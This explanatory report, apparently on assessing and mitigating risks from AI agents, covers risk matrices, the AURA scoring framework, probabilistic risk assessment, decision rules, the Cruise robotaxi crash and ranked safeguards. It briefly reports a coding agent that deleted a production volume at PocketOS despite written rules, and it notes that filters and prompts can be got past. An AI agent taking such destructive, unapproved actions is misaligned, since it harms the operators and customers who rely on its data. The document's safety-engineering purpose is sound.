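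The scores can be highly subjective. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, makes this point about scoring methods in general. It cites the writer Douglas Hubbard, who considers such methods flawed even though many standards endorse them. A team that uses risk priority numbers should at least look separately at everything with a severity of 9 or 10, even if its risk priority number is low.

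### Cox's criticism of the matrix

A matrix avoids multiplying scores, but it can still put risks in the wrong order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of matrices. He noted that organisations used them in areas ranging from terrorism to road building, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. For example, likelihood might count as high above 0.1 and severity above $100,000. A scenario is then red if both are high, amber if only one is, and green if neither is.

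| Scenario | Likelihood | Cost | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rebuild fails and many customers leave | 0.09 | $900,000 | Amber | $81,000 |
| The rebuild overruns and the shop closes for a day | 0.11 | $101,000 | Red | $11,110 |

A scenario's expected loss is its likelihood times the loss it would cause, which is the average loss over many repetitions. A manager who follows the colours will deal first with the scenario whose expected loss is about seven times smaller. The error is worse if the company gives extra weight to losses that could ruin it, because the amber scenario has by far the larger loss and nearly the same likelihood. Moving the boundaries would fix the ranking of these two scenarios but cause the same problem for another pair.

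Larger matrices have the problem too. The edition before MIL-STD-882E put "remote" between one in a thousand and one in a million. With those figures and the matrix above, a 1-in-500,000 chance of losing $10 million (an expected loss of $20) is a serious risk, while a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $9 million (an expected loss of $4,500) is only a medium risk. Cox found a similar reversal in a still older edition, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates it with two fuel leaks.

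Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and frequent harms are mild. Suppose the boundaries are a likelihood of 0.5 and a cost of $500,000, and that in every scenario the likelihood plus the cost in millions of dollars is 0.75. A scenario with likelihood 0.7 and cost $50,000 is amber, with an expected loss of $35,000. One with likelihood 0.4 and cost $350,000 is green, with an expected loss of $140,000. Every amber scenario in this family has an expected loss of at most $125,000 and every green one has at least that much, so ranking them by coin toss would be more accurate. Real scenarios don't follow such an exact formula, but AI agents probably do make many small mistakes and few disastrous ones.

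### The matrix as a sorting device

Defenders of the matrix make a more modest claim for it. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, concedes that matrices can mislead inexperienced or biased users. But he finds that they keep a workshop focused, make priorities more consistent and start discussions, which are sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, he calls Cox's article excellent but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it doesn't reflect real use. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what happens in workshops, which Cox complained hardly anyone had checked.

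Part of the defence holds for the first two-by-two matrix. Every red scenario has an expected loss above $10,000 (0.1 × $100,000) and no green scenario does, so every red risk is larger than every green one. Only the amber risks are uncertain, since they range from a trivial loss to a 5 per cent chance of losing $50 million. A team can therefore start work on the red risks and set the green ones aside, as long as it then estimates the amber ones in numbers.

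Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists common uses of matrices besides sorting, including justifying a proposal and showing that a safeguard has reduced a risk. The colours are poor evidence that a risk has been reduced. If a safeguard cuts the cost of the failed rebuild from $900,000 to $150,000, the expected loss falls by $67,500, but the scenario stays amber. If another safeguard lowers the likelihood of the overrun from 0.11 to 0.09, the expected loss falls by only about $2,000, yet the scenario goes from red to amber.

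### AURA: a score for each action

A workshop can rate a few dozen scenarios, but an agent may need a rating for each command. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a way to produce one automatically. Their framework, published in October 2025 at the University of Exeter, has seven steps:

1. Break the agent's work into separate actions (optional).
2. Describe the context of each action, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user, and look for similar actions in a memory of earlier assessments.
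3. Choose the dimensions of risk that matter, such as privacy, consent or reversibility.
4. Score the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension in each context.
5. Combine the scores into one number and a profile of where the risk lies.
6. Select mitigations.
7. Store the assessment where people can inspect, edit or override it.

A language model does much of the describing and scoring, and asks a person when it is uncertain. Step 5 takes a weighted average. If sᵢⱼ is the score on dimension i in context j, and pᵢⱼ is the weight of that context (the weights within a dimension add up to 1), then the risk on dimension i is

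rᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ.

With a weight uᵢ for each dimension, the overall score, from 0 to 100, is

γ = 100 × (Σᵢ uᵢ rᵢ) ÷ (Σᵢ uᵢ).

Satta Chiris and Mishra give sample thresholds. The system approves the action automatically below 30, applies mitigations from 30 up to 60, and refers the action to a person at 60 or above.

Suppose the agent in the database example proposes to delete the customer table, and the only backup is corrupt. The system scores the deletion on ten equally weighted dimensions. Nine of them, including fairness, consent and transparency, score 0.1 because the deletion raises almost no concern there. Reversibility scores 1.0. The average is (9 × 0.1 + 1.0) ÷ 10 = 0.19, or 19 out of 100, so the system approves the deletion.

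The weights in this test are close to those Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest. Their example gives 50 per cent of the weight to universal dimensions, 40 per cent to industry-specific ones and 10 per cent to action-specific ones. If irreversible deletion counts as action-specific, it can add at most 10 points.

The framework addresses this with a measure of concentration, which is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores and also runs from 0 to 100. Here the standard deviation is 0.27, so the concentration is 54. For actions with a low average but a high spread, the advice is "targeted review of outliers", which would catch the deletion. Developers can also write rules that usually override the score, such as one that always refers a certain kind of action to a person.

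But the concentration measure is optional, and *AURA* gives no figure at which it counts as high. The sample thresholds use only the average, so a developer who implements only those thresholds will allow the deletion. Adding ten dimensions that each score 0.1 would lower the deletion's score from 19 to 14.5 and its concentration from 54 to 39, although the customers would lose just as much.

*AURA* is best read as a design that nobody has yet shown to work. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer one sample case, an agent that signs up for websites. Its score of 58 makes it stop, confirm the user's email address and verify the user's identity before it submits a form. They list benefits such as fewer unintended registrations, but report no measurements of them. They also do not compare the scores with human assessors' scores, or count how many harmful actions the thresholds let through.

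### Probabilistic risk assessment

An alternative to averaging is to follow each scenario through and keep the worst result. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method from the aerospace and nuclear industries. In a nuclear plant, engineers estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, using known failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so assessors have to estimate the probability of each step in other ways.

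They divide a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened. For permanent loss of the customer table during one rebuild, the steps might be:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the table before testing the backup | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The backup then fails to load | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| No other usable copy exists | 1 in 10 | Certain |
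| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The word "given" matters in the third row. If the same full disk spoiled both copies, the second copy offers no protection, and the high estimate is correct.

The result spans a factor of 1,000. A single figure such as 1 in 3,000 would have hidden that uncertainty without reducing it. The true value is more likely to be near the middle of the range than at either end, unless the team has erred in the same direction at every step. For such reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose from nine likelihood bands. The top band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the others fall by orders of magnitude. Six severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood always refers to a stated period, so that assessors don't confuse the likelihood for one command with the likelihood for a month of commands.

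Assessors also record the assumptions behind each estimate, the quality of the evidence and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For the second row, an entry might read: "This assumes the nightly backup still includes this table. The evidence is one successful restore in March. If the table is no longer included, failure is certain." A reader who knows that somebody changed the backup job in April can then correct the estimate, but couldn't if the entry said only "remote".

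When several scenarios concern the same part of the analysis, the method reports the highest risk level among them. The irreversible deletion would therefore keep its full rating no matter how many harmless scenarios were assessed with it. However, the maximum can understate the combined risk. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance of causing the same harm, the chance that at least one of them will cause it is 9.6 per cent, but the maximum is still 1 per cent.

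The method's last step uses a matrix to convert each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, so Cox's reversals can return at this step. They do less damage in this method because the scenarios and reasoning are recorded with the level, and anyone can review them.

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework to assess harm to society from general-purpose AI, such as power grid failures, so a database deletion would rank near the bottom of their severity scale. They chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Experts from established risk fields reviewed the framework as it developed, but its spreadsheet tool was still in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. It is unknown whether two teams using the tool would reach similar ratings.

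### Where the probabilities come from

The estimates in such a table can come from tests, similar systems or expert judgment, but all three are weak sources for a new agent.

Tests are the most direct source of evidence, but they reveal little about rare events. If an agent completes 300 test rebuilds without a bad deletion, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 100, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean rebuilds. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble the live system, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that safeguards which work in testing may fail in deployment. In their example, red-teamers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts. An assessor should consider how the test conditions differ from real use and treat that figure as partial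 evidence about the live system.

Accidents involving similar systems give a rough starting point for judging likelihood. The PocketOS deletion, for example, makes it plausible that another coding agent might delete a production volume. But accident reports alone don't give an accident rate, because nobody publishes how often agents with similar access work without incident. Differences between systems also limit the comparison. An agent running the same model could be far less likely to cause the accident if its access token were narrower, and a new version of the model could behave differently even with the same token.

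Expert judgment fills most of the remaining gaps, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge its problems. People find it hard to tell one small probability from another, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 may mean little more than that the expert thinks the scenario is unlikely. Experts' estimates also tend to stay close to whatever example they have just read, and an expert whose employer wants to launch the agent has a reason to choose a low number. The proposed remedy is for team members to make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and then keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. This guards against complacency, but it also means that a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same agent.

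Dividing a scenario into steps lets a team use each source where it is strongest. In the database case, an engineer can answer the second and third rows in an hour, with a test restore and a search for other copies. Only the first row, about what the agent will do, has to rely on a limited number of tests and somebody's opinion. The team may not need to narrow that estimate, since a successful restore test would be worth an hour's work at either end of the range.

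## How are alternative actions compared?

A high rating means that an action is risky, but the customer table still needs repairing, and the other ways of repairing it may be worse. To compare them, an operator needs a list of alternatives, an estimate of how bad the results of each would be in different circumstances, and a rule for choosing when no action is best in all of them. Most of the theory concerns the rule, but the list probably matters more in practice because the rule can only choose from the actions on it.

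### The list of alternatives

Somebody usually arrives with a proposal, and the discussion easily turns into a vote for or against it. Six prompts help a team to find rivals. For the faulty customer table, they might produce these:

- Do nothing. The application keeps using the wrong entries, and parcels keep going to old addresses.
- Delay. The agent waits until three in the morning, when few customers are using the table, or until somebody has made a fresh backup.
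- Ask a human. Option D, calling an engineer, is the expensive form. A cheaper one is to ask when anybody last restored this backup.
- Make the action reversible. The agent renames the old table instead of deleting it, builds the new one beside it, and keeps the old one for a week.
- Make it smaller. The agent repairs fifty records and stops until somebody has looked at them.
- Do it without AI. If every wrong entry has the postcode in the wrong column, an engineer can write a ten-line script, test it and run it.

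Some alternatives can be combined. For example, a script can run at three in the morning on only fifty records. The team doesn't need to evaluate every combination, but it should have a reason for each prompt it drops.

Doing nothing needs to be listed as an option, with its downsides filled in, because people tend to assume it has none. It is also the baseline for judging what the other actions achieve. If the wrong entries cost the company $50 a week, none of the repairs is urgent and several aren't worth their risk.

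### "No action" in American environmental law

US environmental law has long required this kind of comparison. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency planning an action with significant environmental effects must write an environmental impact statement comparing the proposal with its alternatives. One alternative is "no action", the future in which the agency doesn't go ahead. For a new road, the agency should compare the proposal with a future in which traffic on the old road may keep growing, rather than with today's traffic.

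The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that the act requires agencies to consider reasonable alternatives but not to choose the one that best protects the environment. It quotes the Supreme Court's summary that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

Until 2025, the instruction to include a no-action alternative was in regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, first issued in 1978. The council relied on a 1977 presidential order, but a federal appeals court held that such an order could not give it power to bind other agencies, according to the law firm Venable (2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then rescinded all of the regulations, effective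 11 April, and a final rule has since confirmed the removal, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The act itself remains in force. Congress amended it in 2023, and it now requires a reasonable range of alternatives, including an analysis of the negative environmental effects of not going ahead "in the case of a no action alternative". That wording arguably assumes a comparison with inaction more than it requires one. Each agency now decides the details, and the Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Roundup* describes a patchwork of agency procedures in place of the single framework. The council's September 2025 guidance suggests procedures that agencies could adopt, but *Permitting Reform in Action* (Hernandez, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is not binding. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025) quotes a clause in which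 the Energy Department reserves the right to depart from its own procedures case by case.

Courts have also become less likely to intervene. The Supreme Court ruled on 29 May 2025 that judges owe agencies "substantial judicial deference" when reviewing these documents, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Opponents can still sue an agency under the act for describing the no-action alternative in little detail, but they can no longer cite a government-wide rule.

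### The database example in dollars

For the customer table, suppose the team has narrowed its list to the original four actions but doesn't know whether the backup is current or stale (several weeks out of date). The first two columns of figures below give the loss in each case, in thousands of dollars. These losses are invented, and the other three columns are calculated from them.

| Action | Backup current | Backup stale | Expected loss at a 5% chance of stale | Worst case | Largest regret |
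|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete and rebuild | 1 | 500 | 25.95 | 500 | 494 |
| B: edit in place | 4 | 60 | 6.8 | 60 | 54 |
| C: repair a copy and swap | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D: call an engineer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A causes only a short outage if the backup is current, but it wipes out weeks of sign-ups and orders if the backup is stale. B is slower, and the agent may damage some live records, which matters far more if there is no good backup to restore them from. C never touches the original, so the state of the backup makes no difference. D takes the engineer's time, and the application goes on using wrong entries for a night.

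One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. C dominates D because its loss is 6 and D's is 10, whether the backup is current or stale. Anyone who trusts the table can rule out D without estimating any probabilities. Dominance seldom settles a whole decision. Here it leaves A, B and C, because each is better than each of the others in one state and worse in the other.

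Dominance also assumes that the choice of action doesn't affect which state occurs. If action A deletes both the table and its backup, as a single command did at PocketOS, the outcome given as 1 in the first column can't occur.

### Expected loss

For a whole action, the *expected loss* is the sum of likelihood times loss over both states. If p is the chance of a stale backup, the four actions cost:

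- A: 1 × (1 − p) + 500 × p = 1 + 499p
- B: 4 × (1 − p) + 60 × p = 4 + 56p
- C: 6
- D: 10

At p = 0.05, these come to 25.95, 6.8, 6 and 10, so C is best because its figure is the lowest. The figures for A and B are equal when 443p = 3, or p is about 0.7 per cent, and those for B and C are equal when 56p = 2, or p is about 3.6 per cent. A is therefore best below 0.7 per cent, B between 0.7 and 3.6 per cent, and C above 3.6 per cent.

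The crossing points are often more useful than the expected losses. A team relying only on tests, similar systems and expert judgment will struggle to defend an estimate of 5 per cent, but it may well agree that the chance is above 3.6 per cent, which is enough to choose C.

A company that chooses option A only once pays either $1,000 or $500,000, not the average of $25,950. A large firm that repairs hundreds of tables a year can treat that average as a running cost, but a firm with $300,000 in the bank would go out of business the first time the backup was stale. The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. If half of the $500,000 is customers' wasted time, the company may be tempted to leave that half out.

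### Worst case and regret

The *worst-case* rule ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It also picks C, whose worst outcome is 6, against 10, 60 and 500 for the other actions. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) calls this rule "a blunt tool", particularly where caution is very expensive or means giving up large benefits. Suppose the chance of a stale backup were one in a million and the company made 200 such repairs a year. The rule would still pick C, which costs $5,000 more per repair than A, so the company would pay about $1 million a year to avoid an expected loss of about $100.

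The answer also depends on how pessimistic the team is. Someone can always imagine a worse outcome for D, such as a tired engineer deleting the wrong database.

*Regret* is an action's loss minus the loss of the best action in the same state. If the backup is current, A is best with a loss of 1, and C has a loss of 6, so C's regret is 5. If the backup is stale, C is best and its regret is zero. The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is C, at 5. Unlike the worst-case rule, it considers missed chances to reduce loss as well as disasters.

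Its weakness is that adding an action nobody would choose can change the winner. For example, a team that has set C aside might be choosing between calling an engineer, which costs 10 in either state, and a more careful version of B, which costs 4 if the backup is current and 18 if it is stale. The engineer's largest regret is 6 and the careful edit's is 8, so the team should call the engineer. Option A can't win, because its largest regret is 490, but it costs only 1 if the backup is current. Adding it to the list raises the engineer's largest regret to 9 and leaves the careful edit's at 8, so the rule switches to the careful edit even though neither action has changed.

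Farber favours a compromise when nobody can supply probabilities. The decision-maker takes each action's best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, weights them according to how pessimistic they want to be, and compares the weighted averages. In the database example, the calculation is the same as for expected loss because each action has only two outcomes. Anyone who puts more than 3.6 per cent of the weight on the worst case will choose C. Unlike a probability, however, the weight expresses an attitude, so no test of the backup could show it to be wrong. Farber counts this as an advantage for public decisions, because officials can see the value judgment they should be making, which would otherwise be hidden in the experts' analysis. But the rule ignores everything between the two extremes, so an action that nearly always goes badly can get the same score as one that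 rarely does.

### What it is worth to check first

The team could also find out whether the backup is stale before it chooses. The *value of information* is the difference between the expected loss of the best choice made without the information and the expected loss when the information comes first. Without a check, the best the team can do at a 5 per cent chance is C, which costs 6. With a perfect check, it would choose A when the backup is current and C when it is stale:

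0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25

The check is therefore worth up to $6,000 − $1,250 = $4,750. A test restore that takes an engineer an hour costs much less.

Real checks are imperfect, and errors quickly reduce their value. Suppose the check never rejects a current backup but misses one stale backup in ten. After a clean result, the chance that the backup is stale is about 0.5 per cent, which is just low enough to choose A, and the check is worth $2,280. If it misses one in five, that chance is about 1 per cent, so the team should choose B even after a clean result, and the check is worth only $1,360.

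Information is also worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision. If the company's policy forbids deleting live tables and the team has already ruled out B, it will choose C whatever the test restore shows. The calculation relies on the same probabilities and costs that the team was already unsure of, so it can't measure the value of discovering a problem that isn't in the table.

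### When the list changes

If the team had never thought of repairing a copy, the rules would disagree about the three remaining actions. B would have the lowest expected loss at 5 per cent, 6.8, but the worst-case and regret rules would both select the engineer. People would probably argue at length about which rule was right, even though repairing a copy would be better than any of the three.

Adding the reversible version of A changes the result again. Suppose that renaming the table and rebuilding beside it means a loss of 2 if the backup is current. If the backup is stale, the agent loses 2 putting the old table back and 6 repairing a copy, for a total of 8. With a 5 per cent chance of a stale backup, the expected loss is 2.3, well under half that of C. The largest regret is 2, against 5 for C. C is still better only under the worst-case rule, with a loss of 6 against 8. Renaming has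 the lowest expected loss of the five actions for any chance of a stale backup between about 0.2 and 67 per cent, so the team hardly needs to estimate that chance.

Checking the backup matters less once this option exists. A perfect check still reduces the expected loss to $1,250, but the expected loss without a check is now only $2,300, so the check is worth $1,050 instead of $4,750. Being able to undo an action partly makes up for what the agent doesn't know. This depends on somebody noticing that customers are missing before the old table is deleted, so keeping the table for only an hour would be little better than choosing A.

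### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks to people until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only if it can prove a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk being much smaller.

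This favours the safer action. The rule protects people, so a court wouldn't apply it to a company's lost records, but the database figures can illustrate the arithmetic. If the chance of a stale backup is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 5.12 for B and 6 for C. Moving from B to C increases the loss by 2 when the backup is current and reduces it by 54 when the backup is stale. Weighted by probability, the increase is 1.96 and the reduction is 1.08, a ratio of about 1.8. Someone minimising expected loss would therefore choose B, but few people would call that ratio grossly disproportionate, so the ALARP test would favour C.

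"Gross" has no exact threshold. One company may stop spending on safety when the cost reaches twice the benefit and another at ten times, and each can believe it has complied until a court reviews the case after an accident. The test is also used to decide how much more safety to buy for an activity that somebody has already decided to carry out, so people applying it can easily overlook whether the activity should happen at all.

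### When the table itself is doubtful

The figures in the table are guesses, but a team can check fairly quickly which ones affect the choice. At a 5 per cent chance of a stale backup, C's expected loss is only $800 lower than B's, and B would win if its loss with a stale backup were $40,000 instead of $60,000. The case against A is much stronger, since its loss with a stale backup would have to fall from $500,000 to about $100,000 before it matched C. If the team knows only that the chance is between 1 and 10 per cent, there is a reasonable but not overwhelming argument for C, because its expected loss is at most $1,440 higher than B's, while B's can be $3,600 higher than C's.

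Farber describes Robust Decision Making, a large-scale version of this exercise developed by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. A computer runs each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. The analysts look for plans that do tolerably well in most of them, identify the conditions in which those plans fail, redesign them and run everything again. They want a plan that rarely goes badly wrong, even if another would do better under the team's best guess. The redesign may be the most valuable part. For example, a team that saw A fail whenever the backup was stale might well think of renaming the table.

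Varying the figures can't reveal a missing column. In a well-known experiment that Farber discusses, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn holds half red balls and half blue, and the other holds red and blue in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the first urn whichever colour they are betting on, which makes no sense on the standard theory, because the second urn can't be short of both colours. Farber thinks the preference may be irrational in a laboratory but much more reasonable outside it. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, probably nobody understands the situation, and the truth may resemble neither model, as it would if the urn also contained green balls.

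The best reason for calling an engineer, even though C dominates D, is that the table has no column for a fault in the application that is still writing wrong entries. If there is such a fault and the agent repairs the copy and swaps it in, the customers' addresses will go wrong again overnight, and the company will act on the bad data for a week because it believes the problem is solved. An engineer who looks at the records for ten minutes might ask where the errors came from.

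As a rough calculation, suppose there is a chance q that the analysis has missed a problem of this sort, which would add 200 to the cost of C and nothing to the cost of D. Then C costs 6 + 200q and D costs 10, so the engineer is the better choice if q is above 2 per cent. If the engineer would catch only half of such problems, D costs 10 + 100q and the threshold is 4 per cent. For a new agent on an unfamiliar database, q seems likely to exceed both thresholds.

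The argument needs a limit, because it could otherwise justify calling an engineer before every command. It is strongest when the action is hard to undo, when nobody has done this repair on this system before, or when two team members give very different estimates. If one puts the chance of a stale backup at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 5, averaging the two numbers would be a mistake, because one of them probably knows something that the other doesn't.

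### The Cruise robotaxi

A crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 involved a choice much like the one between acting and waiting for an engineer. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

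In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the sequence from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. He reports that the car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again, and it reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact, because her body was making a wheel slip and the software had detected a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

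Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car's software would choose between pulling over out of traffic and staying where it was, depending on such things as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and so chose to pull over, even though the car had braked on the assumption that the unidentified object ahead might be a person. A mapping error also contributed, because the map had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The car was already in that lane, where it was supposed to end up, so moving brought no benefit even by the software's own standard.

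Pulling over can be a reasonable response in general, because another vehicle can hit a car stopped in the road, and the city's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that such criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over at once. This is a guess, because the published investigation gives no reason except that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". The industry uses this term for a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, but Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal.

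A comparison of the two responses needed a column for a person trapped under the car, and a third row:

| Action | Nobody is under the car | Somebody is trapped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over at once | The lane is clear within seconds | The car drags them |
| Stay stopped until people arrive | The lane is blocked, perhaps for half an hour | The car does no further harm, and rescuers can reach them |
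| Wait for remote staff, then decide | The lane is blocked for a minute or two | Staff can see and hear what happened and keep the car still |

The option in the third row was available that night. The car asked for remote guidance but moved without waiting for an answer. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to one account from the centre, someone there saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. A person with that information would probably have kept the car where it was. Koopman argues that a brief wait is justified after a collision, regardless of public pressure to clear the road.

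Rough figures show that the comparison is one-sided. Suppose that blocking the lane for half an hour costs other people $2,000 in delay and added risk, and that dragging a trapped person does $10 million of harm. (Koopman notes a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million, although a settlement measures what a company paid, not what the victim suffered.) Pulling over is then better than blocking the lane only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 5,000. Waiting two minutes for remote staff might cost only $150, and for pulling over to be better than that, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 67,000. A car that has just hit something it presumes to be a person can't be nearly that sure that nobody is underneath.

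To choose between moving and waiting, the designers needed only to ask what would happen if the car hit someone, stopped, and was wrong about where that person was. The answer doesn't depend on whether anybody could have foreseen how the person got there. Cruise staff called the scenario of a pedestrian thrown across from the next lane "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", while Koopman thinks it was quite foreseeable.

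According to the recall report, Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled units drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to just under three years.

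## How are mitigations chosen and tracked?

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise changed its software so that the car would stay where it was. Training the remote staff to react faster would have done little, because the car began to drag the pedestrian before anyone connected to it. Safety engineers generally prefer measures that don't depend on someone doing the right thing at the last moment, and they rank measures accordingly.

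### The order of preference

The American military standard MIL-STD-882E ranks types of mitigation by how well they tend to work. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, a guide for people who work on defence programmes, gives the top of the list. Designers should first try to choose a design without the hazard, and failing that, alter the design to reduce the risk. An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, combines these as "design for minimum risk" and then lists safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training. For an AI agent that might delete a customer table, the ranking could look like this:

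| Measure | For an AI agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The agent's account has no permission to delete tables | The permissions are what the team thinks they are |
| Design it out | The agent works on a copy | The copy is separate from the live table |
| Add a barrier | A program outside the agent blocks tool calls that delete | The program recognises every such call |
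| Warn | The system asks a person to confirm the deletion | The person reads the request and understands it |
| Rely on procedure | The prompt tells the agent not to delete anything | The model follows the instruction every time |

Barriers rank below permissions because they work only if they detect the dangerous action. A filter that looks for `DROP TABLE`, the usual database command for deleting a table, will let through a `DELETE` command with no conditions, which empties the table. An account without permission to delete can run neither command. At PocketOS, a token that worked only for web domains would have been in the top row, but the company had written safety rules, which are in the bottom row.

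The order is a default, and the best measure may be impractical. For example, an agent that has to remove duplicate customer records needs some power to delete. AcqNotes describes the aim as the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. Teams can also combine measures, but they shouldn't assume that the measures fail independently. If an agent writes its own confirmation requests and has misunderstood the task, it will probably describe the task wrongly to the person approving it.

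### Why prompts and confirmations rank low

An instruction in a prompt is easy to add and may work nearly all the time, but nobody can verify in advance that it will work. Doshi and colleagues describe such requirements as goals that a model interprets probabilistically. Adding a second model to check the first makes failure less likely, but the protection is still probabilistic. If the checker catches 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

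A different problem with confirmation requests is that people stop reading them. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many notifications lead to habituation and "security fatigue", citing a 2016 article by Stanton and others. They give no figures, and the article is older than today's tool-using agents, so this evidence comes from a neighbouring field. The earlier agent, which issues 400 commands a day and makes a dangerous mistake about every 25 days, shows how the problem could arise. Approving every command, at ten seconds each, would take a person over an hour a day. If the system asks only about the four commands a day that delete something, and the dangerous one is always among them, one request in 100 is dangerous, and a person might plausibly stay alert for that.

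A confirmation also covers only what the person sees, which for the calendar agent's user was the new meeting time and not the email.

### From a requirement to an enforceable rule

The calendar agent's two requirements concern private information in emails and prompt notice of changes. A program can't enforce "private" or "promptly" until somebody defines them. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a specification:

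- *Privacy.* All details of an event are private to people who don't attend it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private. Users may confirm privacy labels explicitly. Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to the recipient.
- *Notification.* Each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one `send_email` to every attendee.

The privacy rule concerns the flow of information, and the notification rule concerns the order of actions. In a simplified notation, let D(m) be the set of events whose details went into a message m, and A(e) the set of people who attend event e. Unless the user has released the information, the agent may send m to a recipient r only if

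r ∈ A(e) for every e in D(m).

The email to Bob drew on the work meeting and the medical appointment. Bob attends the meeting but not the appointment, so the rule blocks the email. It would also block a version that paraphrased "treatment" as "a health matter", because the paraphrase still comes from the appointment.

Turning a written requirement into a rule can expose decisions that nobody has made. For example, a requirement to notify attendees of updates doesn't settle whether the agent must notify Bob when an update removes him from the meeting. A program that checks the attendee list after the update would not notify him, so he might still turn up.

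Doshi and colleagues then sort the rules into four tiers of enforcement. They use "flow" for both the movement of data and the sequence of tool calls.

| Tier | What the system does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Refuses an unacceptable flow | Private data can't go into `send_email` |
| Required | Makes a further call compulsory | One email to each attendee must follow every `update_event` |
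| Allowed | Lets a safe flow proceed without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmed | Asks the user about an ambiguous or high-stakes action | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Developers still have to choose how strict to be. Blocking every email after `list_events` would break the notification rule. A less drastic design removes unrelated events from the model's working text before it writes the email, so the message to Bob can't mention them. Doshi and colleagues also suggest that a developer might require confirmation for emails to outsiders and skip it for internal ones. That would reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it wouldn't have helped in their example, where the leak went to the user's colleagues.

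The rules have to run outside the agent, in a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. That program needs information about which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, has only minimal, optional labels for this. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. The program could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when something is labelled "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need something more, such as certification.

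### What the formal check established

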